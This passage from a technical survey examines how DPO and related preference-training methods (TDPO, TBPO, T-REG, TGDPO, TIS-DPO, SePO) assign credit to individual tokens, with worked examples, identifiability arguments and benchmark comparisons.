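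Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when the total reward of each trajectory determines the individual rewards. They use a matrix with a row for each trajectory and a column for each action in each state, where each entry counts how often the trajectory takes that action in that state. Without discounting and with one starting state, the rewards are identifiable only if the rank of the matrix equals the number of columns. The two-token case has four rows and six columns, so the rank is too low and the rewards are not identifiable. The same is true of any longer tree.

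Loops can help identify rewards in other settings. Kim and colleagues advise that a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's utility from its path through a maze should let the mouse stay in place. Some paths then use an action more often than others, which helps separate that action's reward from the rest. A text never returns to an earlier prefix, so this contrast isn't available.

Asking labelers to compare fragments as well as whole responses could narrow the range of token rewards that fit their preferences. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between arbitrary fragments, including single steps and empty ones, determine the reward of every possible transition. But this assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward collected inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give an example where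 that seems unlikely. Two fragments each lose 2 points, but one follows the best route to the goal and the other falls 4 points short of what was achievable. People would probably prefer the first. If they judge fragments this way, their choices reveal advantages rather than token rewards.

### How DPO picks one division

Shaping a reward by a potential $\Phi$ changes its soft value from $V^*$ to $V^* - \Phi$. Setting $\Phi = V^*$ is therefore the only way to make the soft value zero at every prefix, and the central identity shows that the resulting reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio. The condition can also be written as

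$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta} = 1,$$

which just says that the trained policy's probabilities add up to one. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, note the practical benefit. A separate reward model can drift by a constant without changing any preference, whereas a policy cannot, because raising all its log-probabilities by a constant would break the sum.

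For the two-token case, let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference model choose A or B with equal probability at each step. The response AA earns a final reward of $\ln 3$, or 1.099, and the other three earn nothing. Labelers then prefer AA to any other response 75% of the time. The soft value is $\ln 2$ after A, 0 after B and $\ln 1.5$ at the prompt. The credits for AA are

$$\ln 2 - \ln 1.5 = \ln\tfrac{4}{3} = 0.288 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 3 - \ln 2 = \ln\tfrac{3}{2} = 0.405.$$

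The table compares these credits with other token rewards that imply exactly the same preferences:

| Token reward | First A | First B | A after A | B after A | Either after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| AA's reward split evenly | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 | −0.549 | 0 |
| First A heavily penalized | −5 | 0 | 6.099 | 5 | 0 |
| Log ratio, uniform reference | 0.288 | −0.405 | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0 |

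The third row looks perverse because it penalizes the first token of the best response, yet no comparison of complete responses could rule it out. The log-ratio row is more sensible because each entry is a change in soft value, but it is still a convention, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use others. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a member of the class by a least-squares criterion, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) selects one using its own normalization. Choosing the row with the fewest nonzero rewards would give the first row, which is the division that PPO uses.

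### The same reward with a different reference model

Now suppose the reference model writes A after A with probability 0.9, and everything else stays the same, including the final rewards and the labelers' preferences. The soft value rises to $\ln 2.8$ after A and to $\ln 1.9$ at the prompt. The credits for AA become 0.388 for the first A and 0.069 for the second. If the reference model instead wrote A after A with probability 0.1, the credits would be 0.087 and 0.916.

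| Reference probability of A after A | Credit of first A | Credit of second A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.916 | 1.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.388 | 0.069 | 0.457 |

The second A gets more credit than the first in the top two rows and much less in the bottom row. Each split gives correct advantages. When the reference model almost always follows A with another A, the first token removes most of the uncertainty about the outcome, so the second adds little. But someone using these splits to find which token made the labelers like the response would reach opposite conclusions from the same judgements.

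A token's credit can also never exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, because the trained policy cannot give the token a probability above 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, a token that the reference model writes 99% of the time can receive at most about 0.001, however essential it is to the answer. Credit has no lower limit, so a wrong token in the same place can receive a large negative credit. A small positive credit may therefore mean only that the reference model was already likely to write the token.

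The split also depends on $\beta$. With the uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, both tokens of AA receive 0.069, almost exactly the ceiling. Two developers who train on the same comparisons but use different starting models or values of $\beta$ should therefore expect different token credits, even if both fit the preferences perfectly.

### Finite data and the choice made by training

So far the preference probabilities have been known for every pair of responses. Suppose instead that labelers compare only AA and BB, many times, and choose AA 75% of the time. The reference model is uniform and $\beta = 1$. One policy that fits these preferences perfectly starts with A 75% of the time and then picks the second token at random. Another picks the first token at random and then writes A 75% of the time, whichever token came first. Both give AA a probability of 0.375 and BB a probability of 0.125,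 so their DPO loss is identical. But the first policy implies a reward of 0.405 for the first token of AA and 0 for the second, while the other policy implies the reverse.

These two policies are not related by shaping. They give AB different probabilities, 0.375 and 0.125, so comparisons involving AB would distinguish them. More data can remove this ambiguity, but no number of comparisons between complete responses can remove the freedom to shape. A third policy that gives AA a probability of 0.03, BB 0.01, and the remaining 0.96 to the two unjudged responses would fit equally well. Hejna and colleagues note the same problem with their related loss, where policies that put high weight on actions outside the dataset can reach the same optimum.

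If the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare were 48 tokens each, the pairs would contain about 6.2 million token positions but supply at most 64,832 constraints on sums of their log ratios. The constraints are also less exact than in the example. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results assume repeated judgements of each pair, which reveal the exact preference probability. With a single label per pair, a sufficiently flexible model can always lower the DPO loss further by widening the margins, so the size of the credits depends partly on when training stops.

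Because so many policies are available, the one that training reaches depends on the starting point, the network and the optimizer. If the model in the AA and BB example stores separate logits for every prefix and starts at the reference, the first step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the first A twice as fast as that of the second. This happens because both responses push the first choice towards A, while only AA affects the choice after A. The labels contain no evidence that the first A matters more. A real network shares its parameters across prefixes, so training on one response also changes the credits in others.

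*Se-DPO* (2026) offers some evidence that token credits change during training. It ranks tokens by the size of their implicit rewards at successive checkpoints and compares each ranking with the last one. The correlation increases over time, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens remains limited. In a separate run, the paper ranks tokens by the method's own learned credit weights, which are not the log ratios themselves. The early and final top 20% overlapped by 33.6%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Credits would also change during training if they were converging to a unique solution, so these results do not prove that the final credits are arbitrary. A more direct test would be to train several models on the same pairs with different random seeds and compare their final credits.

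Labels on final answers leave the same ambiguity. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the local credits of models trained on these labels "weakly identified" because training constrains only the sum of the log ratios. To address this, they train a value at every prefix.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Someone who only wants a good policy may not need the true token rewards. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by comparing the ambiguity about the reward that a data source leaves with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same optimal policy, it does not matter which one the algorithm finds. The rewards in the first table all give the same policy when optimized with the same reference model and $\beta$.

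Knox and colleagues also defend using an advantage as a reward. They consider a developer who believes the learned function is a reward when it is really the optimal advantage. In their setting, which has no penalty for leaving a reference model, the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one. The highest possible future return is then zero from every state, so the agent can choose the best action without looking ahead. The optimal policies are the same as under the original reward. Treating the advantage as a reward also makes learning easier, because the agent immediately gets the information it needs to act well.

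This defence holds for exact advantages at every state. Knox and colleagues find that learned advantages can cause trouble when the largest advantage in a state is not zero, because the agent may then be drawn into loops or away from them. A DPO model avoids this problem, because text generation never returns to an earlier state and log ratios always satisfy the soft version of the zero condition, but this is true even if its token credits are wrong. Every policy is optimal for its own log ratios, so optimizing them with the same reference model and $\beta$ returns the DPO policy, including any errors on responses missing from the data.

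The defence also covers only methods that add up the credits of complete responses. It doesn't cover methods that score unfinished responses or discount later tokens. It also doesn't cover methods that use individual credits directly, such as keeping only the highest-scoring tokens or flagging a step whose score falls below a threshold. In the example, a rule that keeps the higher-scoring token of AA would select the second A with the uniform reference and the first A when the reference probability is 0.9.

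Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward used for imitation need not match anyone's real intentions as long as it helps reproduce the behaviour, but a reward used to understand what someone wants must match them. Policy training is closer to the first use. Finding the token that spoiled an answer is closer to the second, so a proof that the optimal policy is preserved offers little support for using the reward that way.

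### What SePO's theorem establishes

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, make one of the stronger claims for DPO as a source of token rewards. Their method, SePO, uses log ratios to choose which tokens to train on. In Theorem 1, they state that fitting preferences with DPO leads to "an optimal estimation" of a token reward that is proportional to the log ratio and divides up the reward of the whole response.

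The theorem assumes that any response-level reward is a sum of token rewards. This is always true, since the whole reward could be assigned to the last token. For the same reason, the assumption doesn't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens.

The proof repeats the token-level derivation of DPO, in which the differences in value between neighbouring prefixes cancel when the totals for two responses are compared. Yang and colleagues then conclude that DPO fits "another" token reward, $\hat r$, equal to $\beta$ times the log ratio. This drops the value differences from each token's reward, but the cancellation justifies dropping them only from the difference between totals. Adding to each token's $\hat r$ the change in any potential that is zero at complete responses would give a reward that fits the preferences just as well.

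The theorem identifies one token reward that reproduces the preferences. It does not show that this reward is the best estimate of each token's contribution, because the proof never compares it with a true contribution. The proof also assumes that DPO finds the exact optimal policy, but SePO trains that policy on a random subset of the preference data, and many policies may fit those pairs.

Yang and colleagues, like Rafailov and colleagues, say that the accuracy of the credits depends on the training data. Better coverage would help to choose among policies that fit a small dataset equally well. But even with perfect data, the log ratio would converge to the advantage relative to the reference model, which is only one way of dividing the reward among tokens. SePO's reference model has also been fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the subset. This tends to make tokens typical of good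 responses more probable under the reference model, which lowers the maximum credit they can receive.

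## What changes when the preference loss itself is written per token?

Deriving DPO token by token leads back to the same loss, so a token-level method has to add something. Let $\rho(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ stand for the implicit token reward and $u$ for the margin between the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u)\big],\qquad u = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\rho(s_t^w,y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\rho(s_t^l,y_t^l).$$

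Token-level DPO adds a measure of how far the policy has moved at each prefix. TBPO adds an assumption about preferences between single tokens, T-REG adds scores obtained by prompting, and TGDPO adds the log ratios of a second model.

### A divergence at every prefix

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a different objective. In their method, TDPO, the policy maximises the following at each prefix in the data:

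$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

$A_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary advantage under the reference model, meaning how much the average reward rises if the next token is $a$ and the reference model writes the rest. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the average future reward after $a$. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{Q_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, which gives

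$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \rho(s,a) + \beta \log Z(s).$$

The two responses in a pair pass through different prefixes, so their $\log Z(s)$ terms do not cancel. Subtracting the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's next tokens removes them:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \rho(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(s,b)\big] = \rho(s,a) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

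The advantages of a complete response add up to its reward minus the reference model's average reward for the prompt, which is the same for both responses. Writing $D(y)$ for the sum of these divergences along response $y$, the first version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u - \beta D(y_l) + \beta D(y_w)\big)\Big].$$

$D$ is a forward KL divergence, which grows when the policy assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. The usual RLHF penalty swaps the two models in the divergence.

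In the earlier two-token example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model opens with A or B equally often, then answers correctly 80% of the time after A and 20% after B. TDPO gives the opening A a credit of 0.3, the sum of a log ratio of 0.256 and a divergence of 0.044. A correct answer after A receives 0.2, for a total of 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus its average of 0.5 under the reference model. TDPO divides the same reward among the tokens differently from DPO, using the ordinary value as the shaping potential instead of the soft value. Its credits average zero at each prefix under the reference model.

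DPO's loss is exact for the RLHF objective, so the divergence term does not correct an error in DPO. TDPO's first loss is exact for a more short-sighted objective, which assumes the reference model will finish the response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for TDPO opens with A 99.8% of the time. The best policy for RLHF does so only 80% of the time, because it would almost certainly answer correctly after B too.

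The first loss also has a side effect that Zeng and colleagues wanted to avoid. $D(y_w)$ enters with a plus sign, so training tends to increase the divergence on preferred responses. Their second version blocks this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u - \alpha\big(\beta D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}[\beta D(y_w)]\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the divergence on the preferred response in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the update, so it affects only the update's size. Training then pulls the policy back towards the reference model along rejected responses, where Zeng and colleagues had seen DPO drift fastest. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because values of 1 and above made the reward hard to optimise. The derivation requires $\alpha = 1$ and a gradient through both terms, so it no longer supports this version, which has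 to be judged on its results.

With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, alignment accuracy against the preferred responses was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for the first version and 67.3% for the second. Almost all of the accuracy gain came with the second version, which departs from the derivation. The entropy of sampled responses, a measure of diversity, rose from 3.2 under DPO to 4.7 under the first version and 4.9 under the second.

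### Preferences between single tokens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, an ICML paper, change the model of preferences itself. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), supposes that at each position the preferred response's token beats the rejected response's token with probability

$$P(y_t^w \succ y_t^l \mid s_t^w, s_t^l) = \sigma\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t^w,y_t^w) - Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t^l,y_t^l)\big).$$

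No labeler made these token-level comparisons. Once the two responses diverge, the tokens being compared follow different text, so the fortieth token of one response may have little to do with the fortieth token of the other. Nguyen and colleagues say their method does not merely copy the preference label to every position, because each comparison depends on the prefixes. But the loss still treats the preferred response's token as the winner at every position, even where that response makes a mistake.

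The assumption also conflicts with the usual Bradley-Terry model. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the token probabilities to get a preference between longer stretches of text. If the preferred response has a 75% chance of being preferred at each of two positions, the product is 56% for that response and 6% for the rejected one. These do not add up to 100% because they leave out the cases where each response is preferred at one position. The usual model adds the two score differences before applying the sigmoid, which gives the preferred response 90%.

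Substituting the expression for $Q_{\text{ref}}$ from TDPO gives a margin for each position:

$$m_t = \big[\rho(s_t^w,y_t^w) + \beta b(s_t^w)\big] - \big[\rho(s_t^l,y_t^l) + \beta b(s_t^l)\big].$$

The state baseline $b(s)$ estimates $\log Z(s)$. By position $t$, the preferred response may already be in a better state than the rejected one, and without the baseline the loss would attribute that difference to the next token. In the variant TBPO-Q, a small network is trained to predict $b$ from the language model's last hidden layer, without passing its gradients back into the language model. TBPO-A replaces $b$ with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which gives each token the same score as in TDPO's first version.

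The model's odds that the rejected token wins are $R_t = e^{-m_t}$. Density-ratio matching trains these odds to agree with the true odds $R^*$. For a convex function $h$, the mismatch is the Bregman divergence

$$h(R^*) - h(R_t) - h'(R_t)(R^* - R_t),$$

the gap at $R^*$ between the curve $h$ and its tangent at $R_t$. It is zero only when the two odds are equal. Nobody knows $R^*$, but averaging over the recorded preferences removes it and leaves a computable loss:

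$$h'(R_t)R_t - h(R_t) - h'(1/R_t).$$

One choice of $h$ turns this into $-2\log\sigma(m_t)$, the DPO loss applied to a single position. DPO sums over all the tokens before applying the sigmoid once, so every token gets an equally strong update. TBPO applies the loss at each position and then averages, so positions that the policy already separates well get weaker updates. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues use an $h$ for which the loss is $(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1)/4$. This behaves like the logistic loss for small margins but keeps pushing large ones upwards. The average stops at the end of the shorter response, so the extra tokens in the longer one have no effect.

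With Llama 3 8B, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics was 66.2 for DPO, 70.4 for TBPO-Q and 70.5 for TBPO-A. Removing the baseline lowered the TBPO average to 68.4, so about half of the gain over DPO came from the baseline and half from the per-position loss. With Mistral 7B, the gain was only about 1.5 points. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the pairs, TBPO-Q fell to 67.5 on Llama 3, but they did not retrain DPO on the same noisy data for comparison.

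### Scores from two opposing prompts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, keep DPO's loss and ask the reference model which tokens look good. They place the user's question and the response in two prompts. One asks for a rewrite that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other asks for one that is unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent and verbose. The model does not actually rewrite anything. Zhou and colleagues run the original response through it after each prompt and compare the probabilities of each token:

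$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - \frac{1}{2}.$$

A token that is three times as likely after the first prompt scores 0.25, and one that is equally likely after both scores 0. The scores enter the loss as a regularizer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[w \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \sum_t \beta\, \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad w = \sigma(-u).$$

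The factor $w$, which training treats as a constant, is the same one DPO uses to scale its update for the pair. The regularizer raises the log ratios of tokens with positive scores and lowers those of tokens with negative scores, but it sets no target for either.

The sum of the two gradients is DPO's usual update with each token's contribution multiplied by $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in the preferred response and by $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in the rejected response. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, and the scores $\hat r_t$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so no token's update changes by more than 25%.

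T-REG was tested on two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses against those of a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, T-REG raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 47.0% to 50.8% and its Arena-Hard win rate from 35.9% to 40.3%. With Gemma 2 9B, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without the length adjustment fell by half a point. Fixing $w$ at the same value for every pair removed most of the gain on Llama.

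The evidence that T-REG improves token credit itself is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues show three hand-picked tokens, including a word wrongly written in capitals, to which DPO gives a positive reward and T-REG a negative one. They acknowledge having no quantitative test.

### Weights from an already trained DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with DPO and then use its log ratios to guide a second round of training. With $\hat r_t = \hat\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$, the loss is

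$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TGDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} (1+\alpha\hat r_t^w)\,\rho(s_t^w,y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} (1-\alpha\hat r_t^l)\,\rho(s_t^l,y_t^l)\right)\right].$$

TGDPO's multipliers have the same form as T-REG's, but they also count towards the margin. *TD-DPO* (2026) accordingly lists TGDPO among the token-weighting methods and T-REG among those that use richer supervision. A token that the first model made more likely gets a larger update in a preferred response and a smaller one in a rejected response.

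The multiplier amounts to giving each token its own $\beta$, so how freely the policy can depart from the reference model varies by token. A larger multiplier strengthens the token's update during training, but it also reduces the log ratio needed to account for the same reward.

The derivation treats each prefix as a separate one-step problem, which leaves $\log Z(s)$ terms that do not cancel between the responses. Zhu and colleagues drop them, arguing that they do not depend on the policy and that the sigmoid is increasing, so the same policy maximises the preference probability with or without them. This is true for a single pair with a single label, but not for a dataset in which one policy must fit many pairs or conflicting labels. If labelers choose one response 75% of the time and the dropped terms sum to $c$, the full loss is lowest when the remaining margin is $\ln 3 - c$, whereas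 the simplified loss is lowest at $\ln 3$. Zhu and colleagues' argument would also make the length penalty proposed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* pointless, because that penalty is also constant for each pair.

Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. All three are percentage points of win rate. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, also has a ten-point score, which rose by only 0.2 in the run with the 7.5-point gain. The table shows the change from DPO in each setting, where PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that ranked the training responses:

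| Model and ranking | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | +2.2 | +3.9 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | +1.7 | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | +6.2 | +2.2 | +7.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | +2.2 | +4.3 | +3.8 |

The Arena-Hard gains are the most consistent. On MT-Bench, a difference of 7.5 points is 12 of 160 judgements, and each win rate has a standard error of almost 4 points.

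It is less clear that token guidance produced these gains. For Llama 3 8B with PairRM, Zhu and colleagues list $\hat\beta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Under their formula, if the first model doubled the probability of a token in a preferred response, that token gets a multiplier of 1.003. A hundredfold increase gives only 1.023. The loss should then be almost the same as DPO's with $\beta = 0.1$, the value they use for the second round. But in that setting, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ had a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while TGDPO had 43.9%. Either the code scales the token rewards differently from the formula, or something else differs between the runs. Raising $\hat\beta$ to 0.1 gave 42.8%, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that TGDPO is robust to the quality of the token rewards.

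TGDPO also held up better under long training. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss converged, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's best result came at convergence.

The choice of the first model can greatly affect the results. Starting from a Llama 3 8B model without preference training, TGDPO had a 12.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when its rewards came from DPO, compared with 9.9% for DPO itself. When its rewards came from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, its win rate was 26.9%, compared with 16.4% for SimPO.

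### Where the token-level information comes from

TDPO and TBPO add no evidence about which tokens led to the preference. TDPO measures how much the next-token distributions of two models already used in training differ at each prefix. TBPO assumes that the label for the whole response also holds at every position. Both need more computation than DPO. Nguyen and colleagues measured 33% more training time for TDPO and 41% to 54% more for TBPO.

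TGDPO uses a score for each token, but its first model learned that score from comparisons between whole responses. The score therefore has the same ambiguity as DPO's token credits, and obtaining it takes a complete extra training run. Only T-REG adds information from outside the comparisons, by using the reference model's estimate of what a better or worse answer would look like. This takes two extra passes over each response, and it is only as good as that estimate.

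Zhou and colleagues tested replacing T-REG's prompted scores with DPO log ratios. On Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell only from 50.8% to 49.8%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 40.3% to 36.9%, close to that of plain DPO. At least in this setting, the prompted scores were more useful than the DPO log ratios.

### How later papers rank these methods

TDPO's advantage over DPO in 2024 has not held up consistently. Where the table gives two figures, they are for its first and second versions:

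| Source and model | Measure | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 47.0 | 45.4, 43.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 35.9 | 29.1, 34.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Average of six benchmarks | 59.3 | 58.4 |
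| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Average of six benchmarks | 66.2 | 67.9 |

The strongest evidence against TDPO comes from Zhou and colleagues, who searched its recommended range of settings and found that both versions still did worse than DPO on every measure, including on Gemma 2 9B. Zhu and colleagues found TDPO almost level with DPO, but they scaled the divergence term by 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the original paper, which probably made their TDPO close to DPO. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), TDPO's average rank across benchmarks was between eleventh and twelfth on both Llama 3 8B models.

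TGDPO's lead over TDPO also looks smaller in later work. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the two methods in two sets of experiments. TGDPO led by 1.5 and 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the methods were within 0.2 points on Arena-Hard, and TDPO scored slightly higher on MT-Bench.

The reported gains over DPO depend heavily on how carefully each paper tuned its DPO baseline. In the PairRM experiments of Zhu and colleagues, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO from 34.8% to 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a larger gain than TGDPO made over DPO in any of the four settings in the earlier table. Nguyen and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for DPO, so part of TBPO's lead might disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

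## Does weighting or selecting tokens improve preference training?

Methods that weight tokens unequally, or drop most of them, usually beat DPO in the papers that introduce those methods. Few of these papers test whether the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. In one that does, choosing tokens at random works clearly worse. In another, most of the gain comes from giving both responses the same total weight.

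Most of these methods multiply each implicit token reward in DPO's margin by a weight $\omega_t$:

$$u_\omega = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \omega_t^w\, \rho(s_t^w,y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \omega_t^l\, \rho(s_t^l,y_t^l).$$

DPO sets every weight to 1. Token selection sets the weight to 1 for the tokens it keeps and 0 for the rest.

### How weights change the margin and the update

With fixed weights, a training step pushes up the log-probability of each preferred token in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-u_\omega)\,\omega_t^w$, and pushes down each rejected token in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-u_\omega)\,\omega_t^l$. In the earlier example, a labeler preferred "It is 56" to "It is 54", with $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit rewards were −0.022 for "It", 0 for "is", 0.069 for "56" and −0.139 for "54". The table shows four ways to weight the three tokens of each response:

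| Weights, preferred | Weights, rejected | Margin | Net push on "It" | Push on "56" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.416 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.186 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Doubling the number's weight less than doubles its push, because the larger margin shrinks the update for the whole pair. Dropping "It" and "is" changes nothing here, since both responses contain them and their pushes already cancel. In the last row, the weights differ between the responses, so the pushes no longer cancel. Training then pushes "It" up as hard as "56", although both responses begin with "It" and the label provides no evidence about that token. This can happen in practice, because several of the methods below compute weights separately for each response.

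### Weights from the contrast between two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, borrow importance sampling, a technique for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. They argue that training would be most stable on ideal data in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position. Real data are not like this, so they treat them as a distorted sample of the ideal data and correct for the distortion with a weight that is exponential in the token's reward. They estimate that reward by comparing a model $\pi^+$ that leans towards good responses with a model $\pi^-$ that leans towards bad ones:

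$$\omega_t = k\,\exp\left(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)},\; L,\; U\right)\right).$$

The clamp keeps the log ratio between $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$. The constant $k$ is 1, and $\mu$ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. A token twice as likely under $\pi^+$ as under $\pi^-$ therefore gets a weight of 2 in a preferred response and 0.5 in a rejected one. As with TGDPO's multipliers, a larger weight strengthens a token's update but keeps the best policy closer to the reference model at that token. The loss also includes TDPO's divergence terms with the same weights, but removing them made little difference.

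Liu and colleagues tried three ways of building the two models: giving one model opposite prompts ("harmless" and "harmful" assistant), fine-tuning separate copies on the preferred and rejected responses, and running DPO twice, once with the labels swapped. They then sent harmful requests to the trained Llama 2 7B models and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to count safe answers:

| Method | Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF data | Safe answers, Anthropic data | GPT-4 win rate against DPO, PKU-SafeRLHF data |
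|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | – |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% | 49.4% |
| TIS-DPO, separate fine-tuning | 89.6% | 81.4% | 66.7% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO run twice | 96.7% | 92.6% | 79.3% |

These gains are large, and extra computation does not explain them. DPO reached 79.8% on the PKU-SafeRLHF data when trained for three epochs, which takes about as much computation as TIS-DPO with its two extra models. The strongest version of TIS-DPO was also less sensitive to bad labels than DPO. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels in 20% of the pairs, it fell by 3.5 points, while DPO fell by 9.2.

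However, the weights may also change a token's probability when the pair contains no evidence about it. If both responses start with the same token, and $\pi^+$ gives it twice the probability that the other model does, training pushes the token's probability up with weight 2 and down with weight 0.5. The token therefore becomes more likely. TIS-DPO thus passes some of the difference between the two models directly to the trained model, which is closer to distillation than to weighting.

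### Training a large model on tokens chosen by a small one

SePO uses the log ratios of a small DPO model to choose tokens for a larger policy. Yang and colleagues keep the 30% of tokens with the highest log ratios in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected response. The larger policy then learns to raise the average log-probability of the selected preferred tokens relative to that of the selected rejected ones. This is close to SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability over all tokens, so SimPO is a better baseline than DPO. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard:

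| Policy | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.8, 10.2 | 11.8, 8.0 | 14.3, 10.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 7.8, 8.5 | 13.6, 9.6 | 14.4, 10.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 13.7, 13.5 | 16.4, 14.7 | 17.5, 15.5 |

Yang and colleagues used a 1.1-billion-parameter model to select tokens for both Llama policies and a 1-billion-parameter model for Pythia. SePO beat SimPO on both measures for all five policies they tested, but often by only about a point, which is less than the standard error of a single win rate.

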